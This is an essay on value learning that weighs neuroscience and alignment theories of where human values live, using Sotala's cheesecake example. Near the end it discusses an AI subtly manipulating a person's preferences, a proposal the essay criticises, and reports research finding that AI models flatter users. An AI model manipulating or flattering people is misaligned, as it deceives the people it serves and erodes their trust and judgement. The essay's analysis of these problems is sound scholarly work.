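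Their main evidence comes from atlases that classify mouse brain cells by their active genes. Researchers found the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, not in the cortex as they had expected. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learning system can grow by copying its parts, but that each innate drive or reflex needs its own hardware. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to move with precise timing, in coordination with breathing. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in these regions can produce thirst, itch, nausea or even something like the experience of social isolation.

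Chen and Macosko describe hundreds of specialised circuits, which fits poorly with Cannell's claim that so little is innate. Sotala could count these circuits as part of the reward machinery, which Cannell admitted was complicated, but then most of what matters about the player would be in a part that Sotala's essay doesn't describe. However, the atlases don't establish what the circuits do. A great variety of cells would also be useful for breathing and digestion, so the variety doesn't show how many of them deal with reward.

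### Two parts or many?

Another commenter objected that Byrnes had matched the player to the wrong part of the brain. The player in Sotala's model produces unconscious coping strategies, such as the new employee's habit of keeping quiet in meetings. People learn these strategies, so by Byrnes's own account they must be in the cortex, along with the character.

In the commenter's comparison with machine learning, the character is a trained neural network and the player is backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts the network's connections to reduce its errors. Both are in the cortex, and the subcortical circuits supply the reward signal. This seems to me the clearest way to divide the model, and it explains some of the confusion about the player's values. Backpropagation has no aims and will train a network on whatever signal it gets. Sotala is describing this learning procedure when he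 writes that the player has no values, but he is looking for the reward signal when he goes through lists of basic needs.

The same commenter thought the two-layer picture was more wrong than right, and preferred to think of the mind as many agents. On that view, coping strategies are predictions that exist alongside the conscious self, such as "if I speak up, they will laugh at me", and a person could discover them by asking herself what she expects. Sotala had developed a similar model in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, where he describes the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no straightforward hierarchy. If people can question these subagents, methods like Armstrong's, which also work by asking questions, can reach much of what Sotala assigned to a hidden player.

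### Salt and fear

Salt-deprived rats, an example Sotala had already used in 2016, show how a fixed reward system can suddenly change what an animal wants. In an experiment published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge repeatedly slid a metal lever into a rat's cage and then squirted a salt solution, which they compared to the Dead Sea, into its mouth. The rats learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, a state none of the animals had experienced before, and brought the lever back without giving any salt. The rats rushed to the lever and gnawed it the first time it reappeared, although they had only ever found the taste of the solution disgusting.

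In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, an animal stores a value for the lever and revises it only after a new reward or punishment. If the stored value were −5, a rat would keep avoiding the lever until it tasted the salt again and liked it. But the rats stopped avoiding the lever before tasting the salt again, because they had learned that the lever predicted salt, and their brains recalculated the value of salt when their bodies lacked it.

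This fits Byrnes's view well. The state of the rats' bodies changed, while what they had learned and, presumably, the rule for valuing salt stayed the same. The result also shows that a change in wants, even a complete reversal, is poor evidence that the reward mechanism has changed. But the need for salt is ancient and simple, and the experiment cannot show whether the brain revalues generosity or a career in the same way.

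Sotala's own evidence for change comes from *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, a book on psychotherapy by Bruce Ecker and colleagues. In one kind of case, a person has learned to expect terrible consequences from showing confidence, so she holds herself back. Therapy brings that expectation to mind together with an experience that contradicts it, and she stops holding back. Ecker and colleagues attribute such changes to memory reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, so new information can alter it before the brain stores it again.

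The idea has good support from animal studies. In 2000 Karim Nader and colleagues trained rats to fear a tone, later reminded them of it, and then injected their amygdalas with a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The rats then feared the tone much less, but the drug had no such effect without the reminder.

Human results are less reliable. Daniela Schiller and colleagues (2010) taught volunteers to expect a mild shock when they saw a coloured square. The next day they showed the square many times without shocks, which normally reduces fear only for a while. One group saw a single reminder ten minutes beforehand, another saw it six hours beforehand, and a third saw none. A day later, fear had returned in all but the ten-minute group. But when Chalkia and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2020, with a plan registered in advance, the reminder did not stop the fear from returning.

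The failed replication casts doubt on the mechanism, or at least on anyone's ability to trigger it on demand. It doesn't show that therapy fails, since people can lose a fear in other ways. Even a perfect replication would have done little to settle the dispute between Sotala and Byrnes, because the volunteers only learned to expect a shock from a square and then learned not to, while the shocks themselves remained just as unpleasant.

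### Values that outgrow their rewards

Two later theories keep the idea that reward shapes people's values but deny that the values are just strategies for getting it.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. They assume, as Cannell and Byrnes do, that the cortex learns almost everything and that reward comes from simple innate circuits. When a baby happens to drink some juice, the sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the drink. With enough repetition, this produces a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active around juice and steers the child towards it. An adult has many shards, which the theory describes as competing and bargaining with one another. Her juice shard makes her want juice rather than reward, and she can want juice without knowing what reward is.

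Shard theory resembles Sotala's work on subagents and shares his claim that learning from reward produces conscious values, but it drops his suggestion that the deeper rewards are the real values. If a woman learned to be kind because kindness was once rewarded, kindness is now one of her values, and she might reasonably refuse a treatment that would replace it. This is close to what Sotala wrote in 2016 about values that people come to hold for their own sake. Byrnes's account also allows for such a refusal, though he puts more weight on how reward continues to shape desires, which includes removing those that are no longer rewarded.

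Beren Millidge put even less weight on the reward layer in "The computational anatomy of human values" (2023). He thinks human values are mainly social constructions, which exist in the brain as webs of associations between words and concepts. Innate drives still matter. For example, gaining status feels good directly, and such drives also influence which ideas about values spread through a culture. But people mostly pursue status through ideas they have learned from others, such as honour or success. Millidge's account keeps Sotala's two layers and his emphasis on social reward, but in it the content of a person's values comes largely from their culture.

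Byrnes disagreed with Millidge about language, arguing that values must attach to concepts rather than words, because many words have two meanings and people have no trouble valuing one and not the other. He also saw no reason to treat impressing one's friends as a lesser kind of reward than eating when hungry. Millidge agreed that status brings a direct reward, but he still thought that people act mostly on more complex values, which they hold in language.

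## Which layer an AI should learn from

In his reply under Sotala's essay, Byrnes pointed out that facts about the brain cannot settle which part of it an AI should serve. He doubted that a theory based only on the character could be "wrong", because what counts as someone's values is a normative assumption that people can make as they like. Since he is himself a character, he wrote, "I don't particularly care what the player wants".

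Sotala answered with an example he called silly. Someone consciously wants as much cheesecake as possible to exist. She generally feels unsafe, and part of her brain associates cheesecake with safety, so it predicts, without her knowing, that enough cheesecake would make her feel safe. She programs an AI to extract the values of her character. It correctly identifies that she wants lots of cheesecake and fills the world with it. She then finds that she isn't as happy as she had somehow expected, and all her theories about why cheesecake is the best use of atoms "start feeling somehow hollow".

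This is a good argument against ignoring the player, but the character is the one who ends up disappointed. She relied on a false prediction and would presumably have asked for something else if she had known it was false. Byrnes could therefore accept the example and still care only about characters, as long as the AI serves the character as she would be with better information. A harder case for him would be a woman who writes poetry that nobody reads, knows that a prestigious job would be more rewarding, and still prefers the poetry. We can't infer from the cheesecake example what an AI should do for her.

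### What Armstrong's agenda can do about the cheesecake

In his 2019 agenda, published the year before Sotala's essay, Armstrong considered wants based on mistaken beliefs. He describes a person who wants to date someone because they think it would make them happy and respected. The AI would record happiness and respect as the person's preferences, and would push them away from the relationship if they were deluded about what it would bring. Similarly, the AI could record safety as the cheesecake lover's preference and look for something that would actually make her safe.

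People often imagine that reaching a goal will bring a lasting contentment that they would not in fact feel. Armstrong is willing to call a preference built on this mistake factually wrong. When a concept breaks down in an unfamiliar setting, he would have the AI fall back on the concept's associations. For example, someone who prefers "natural" products may be thinking of things that are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply in such a setting.

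All this depends on the AI finding the link between cheesecake and safety. Armstrong suggests treating aliefs, automatic attitudes that can conflict with what a person believes, as subconscious partial preferences. So Sotala goes a little too far when he says that everything in the agenda is based on the character. Armstrong admits that using aliefs gets tricky, because people are content to fear fire, many would like to stop fearing aeroplanes, and on a fairground ride they want to be neither terrified nor bored. Whether the AI would find the link between cheesecake and safety depends on how the woman's brain stores it.

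| How the link to safety exists | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| She thinks "cheesecake will make me safe" | Record safety as the preference and correct the belief |
| She has never thought about it, but would say so if asked | Find the link by asking |
| Her brain predicts safety, but she cannot report it | Find the link only by examining her brain or interpreting her behaviour |
| Past rewards made cheesecake attractive, and no prediction about safety remains | Find no false belief, and take the want at face value |

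*One-step hypotheticals*, the post that develops Armstrong's questioning method, supports the idea that asking people can reveal a good deal, because many of their preferences are "accessible but not accessed". It cites Wei Dai's point that translators have a great deal of trained knowledge that they can't reach by introspection but can use once they see a sentence. However, if someone asked Sotala's cheesecake lover why she wanted so much of it, she would probably answer with her theory about atoms. For a link she can't report, Armstrong's best hope is a future brain scanner much better than today's. Until then, he would rely on psychology and on what people say when they are likely to be truthful.

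The agenda is least useful when no prediction remains. Armstrong tells a story, which he says is not literally true, in which evolution first creates animals that act on instinct and have no preferences. Newly hatched turtles, for example, crawl towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land, and artificial lighting now leads them astray. In the story, preferences appear only in animals that plan, because they need a way to rank their plans. By this standard, a player that just adjusts its behaviour in response to reward has no preferences for the AI to collect, which is close to what Sotala came to suspect. But this doesn't help the woman, because her conscious wish for cheesecake appears in her mental models and therefore counts, even though a process with no preferences put it there.

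An AI could avoid the worst outcome by delivering one cheesecake and checking whether she feels any safer. The agenda permits this, since it lets a person's later preferences count as evidence about earlier ones. Armstrong also argues that a clever AI should avoid any failure that people would easily recognise, such as ending all human contact because it is sometimes painful. Covering a planet in cheesecake would be another. Failures in ordinary cases are harder to recognise. If a man spends thirty years chasing promotions to feel adequate, his friends and the AI may both see nothing wrong.

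Even if the AI found the link, the person might not accept it. Armstrong suggests involving people in building their own utility functions so that they are more likely to approve of the result. He also suggests that, if the function seems quite safe, the AI might subtly manipulate a person's preferences towards it. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and want to rebel more. The objection seems right, and manipulation would also be an odd way to treat someone whose values the AI is supposed to be learning.

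### A compromise between the layers

Wei Dai had described a similar choice a decade earlier in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009). In his toy model, the master represents the unconscious parts of a mind and wants health, sex, status and power. The slave represents the conscious parts, controls what the agent says and does, and wants pleasure and whatever else the master makes it want. The master can reward the slave or rewrite its values directly. For example, a number theorist might suddenly decide that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics, without realising that the change serves the master's desire for status.

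Dai asked which preferences an AI should extract from such an agent. If we treat the agent as a whole, the master's goals seem to be the real ones, and the slave's seem to be means to them. But the slave is the conscious part, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The slave's preferences keep changing, however, so if the AI extracted only those, the result would depend on when it did so. Dai thought this "element of randomness seems wrong". A third possibility is a compromise between master and slave, which he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, though he wasn't sure he understood the reasons for it.

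In the discussion that followed, Dai accepted that the master and slave would want to get along from day to day, but asked whether the slave would have to respect the master's preferences if it could take over completely, for example by creating a powerful AI with values the slave chose. The reply was that a complete takeover is hard to imagine without redesigning the human mind. But an AI that learned only from the character would come close to what Dai described, because it would shape the world around conscious preferences and leave the player to adapt.

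Compromise makes more sense in Dai's model than in Sotala's. Dai's master has definite goals, so it could get more or less of what it wants. If Sotala's player has no values, it has none to include in a compromise. The same problem affects the reader's suggestion of giving the player pleasure and the character everything else. In rejecting that suggestion, Sotala mentioned a speculative explanation for why the player seems to set a new target whenever a person reaches the old one. The brain may be able to represent only a limited range of utility, so it resets the scale as life improves. A salary that felt like a ten last year feels like a five now. Resetting the scale leaves room for the next raise to feel better, but it also makes a person's preferences inconsistent over time.

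These shifting targets are a problem for Armstrong too, because his procedure describes a person's preferences at roughly one moment. He recognises that many people see moral growth as part of who they are. An AI could let their values change within certain limits, but he thinks changing values always loses some efficiency, so people would need a strong reason to keep changing. He leaves this problem for further work.

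### Other people's models

Another commenter under Sotala's essay agreed with Byrnes that the player "can just go jump in a lake", but suggested that an AI should learn the models people use to explain one another, rather than look for values in either layer. When someone makes bizarre excuses, we explain the behaviour by unconscious motives. In other cases, the simplest explanation is that people want what they consciously say they want.

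Charlie Steiner (2020) developed the same idea that February in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*. He argued that values exist only as parts of some model of a person, and that the right model is the one humans think is best. To find that model, an AI has to model how people prefer to be modelled, and then perhaps model their preferences about that as well. Steiner compares this to flashing his headlights at another driver and expecting the driver to work out why. This involves several layers of one person modelling another, but in conversation a few layers are enough. He hoped that value learning could also stop after a few layers, though he worried that the layers might multiply without ever leading to an answer.

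Armstrong made a related proposal in *Humans interpreting humans*, which points out that people understand each other in very similar ways. If somebody turns red, shouts and punches you, they are probably angry with you. An AI could use this shared understanding to tell preferences from mistakes. It might work well for the cheesecake, since a friend could easily guess that the woman was looking for comfort. But her friend, priest and therapist may explain her behavior differently, and they could all be wrong. Shared models also don't remove the choice Byrnes described, because someone still has to decide whose explanation counts.

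### Reward as evidence

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell give reward a different role. For them, a system learns if its behaviour adapts to its surroundings, but to learn about something it needs an internal picture that it revises in light of evidence. Sotala's player clearly learns, but it may not learn about anything. In Wentworth and Lorell's account, people use reward as evidence about their own values, which they cannot access directly, and the reward signal is not itself what they value.

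One of their examples is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. A person may feel disgust when eating it because she doesn't value the dish, or because humans have a built-in aversion to ants in the mouth. They compare this to wet pavement, which is weaker evidence of rain once you notice that the sprinklers are on. To use invented numbers, suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she values escamoles. If she would feel disgust 10% of the time when she valued them and 90% of the time when she didn't, one disgusting mouthful would reduce her estimate to 10%. If the aversion means she would feel disgust 80% of the time even when she valued them, the same mouthful would reduce her estimate only to 47%.

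This view fits Sotala's example. The woman learns from her disappointment that she didn't value cheesecake as much as she thought, but she doesn't have to conclude that she values only the feeling of safety. The view also allows for a case one reader raised, a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't want to, because his pleasure may come from a reaction that is weak evidence of his values. It is less clear what these "real values" correspond to in the world. Lorell acknowledged the question and said that he and Wentworth might write about it later.

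An AI could make similar inferences about someone else. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the problem that people care about far more than they can show in their behaviour. He argues that human values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some of a person's values from their other values. Suppose safety is worth 10 to the woman and she thinks cheesecake has an 80% chance of providing it. Cheesecake is then worth 8 to her. If the true chance is 5%, an AI that understands this structure can predict that cheesecake's worth to her will fall to 0.5 once she learns the truth. In slides from 2026, de Font-Reaulx also treats reward signals as evidence, in this case about a quantity of "basic value" that the mind represents as its target. He lists "What is basic value?" among the objections he has to answer.

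### Work since the agenda

Armstrong later co-founded the company Aligned AI to work on concept extrapolation, or how an AI should extend what it has learned to situations unlike those it was trained on. In *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, he wrote that extrapolating values is necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. One commenter complained that the post implied an exciting development without saying what was new.

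*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* describes the basic method. The AI keeps every extrapolation of its reward data that is consistent with its training and picks a safe one. In Aligned AI's first test problem, the training pictures show lions in the desert and huskies in the snow, so an AI could be learning to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds. A later test used CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. When the coin is moved, an ordinary agent tends to run to the end anyway. In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues reported that their agent went for the coin without any new information about reward. Shallow Review, a catalogue of AI safety research, now lists Armstrong under work on guiding models during pretraining, the first stage of training.

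Concept extrapolation is a sensible way to handle the cheesecake example. If the woman has only ever eaten cheesecake in her grandmother's kitchen, her history fits both a love of cheesecake and a need for safety. An AI that kept both possibilities open would not fill the world with cheesecake. But it would first have to identify safety as a possibility, and an unconscious need is much harder to identify than a coin in a video game.

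Roger Dearnaley proposed in December 2025 to ground value learning in evolutionary psychology, which studies how natural selection shaped the human mind. An AI would then learn from the process beneath both of Sotala's layers, which made certain things rewarding. This could help with needs that people can't report, since the AI could expect people to want safety and company without asking them. However, evolution also explains why people enjoy seeing their enemies suffer. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that many approaches to alignment must deal with evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that gives us reason to distrust them. An AI may learn from evolutionary psychology where a value came from, but someone still has to decide whether to keep it.

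Other researchers want to replace preferences with something closer to people's reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences leave out much of what human values mean, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured on one scale. It proposes aligning an AI with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and negotiated by the people affected. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the common assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values. On The Jim Rutt Show, Joe Edelman, who works on what he calls full-stack alignment, criticised systems that learn from clicks and thumbs-up ratings, and wanted them to also consider norms and values.

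These critics agree with Sotala that preferences are not basic, but they don't propose that the AI learn from the player. People can state and discuss norms and reasons, so in his terms these belong to the character. An AI that learned them might not discover the cheesecake lover's hidden need either, unless talking about her reasons made her doubt them.

Research on flattery shows why ratings are a poor guide. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the answers as better,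 trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

An AI trained to earn high ratings would therefore learn to flatter people, even when this makes their quarrels worse. But the result doesn't show that people have two layers of values. Someone with a single set of values could give the same ratings if she mistook agreement for good judgement. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not how their relationships turned out, and some participants may have been in the right. The experiment doesn't favour learning from the player either. Approval is probably rewarding in itself, so an AI that learned from people's immediate rewards might flatter them just as much.
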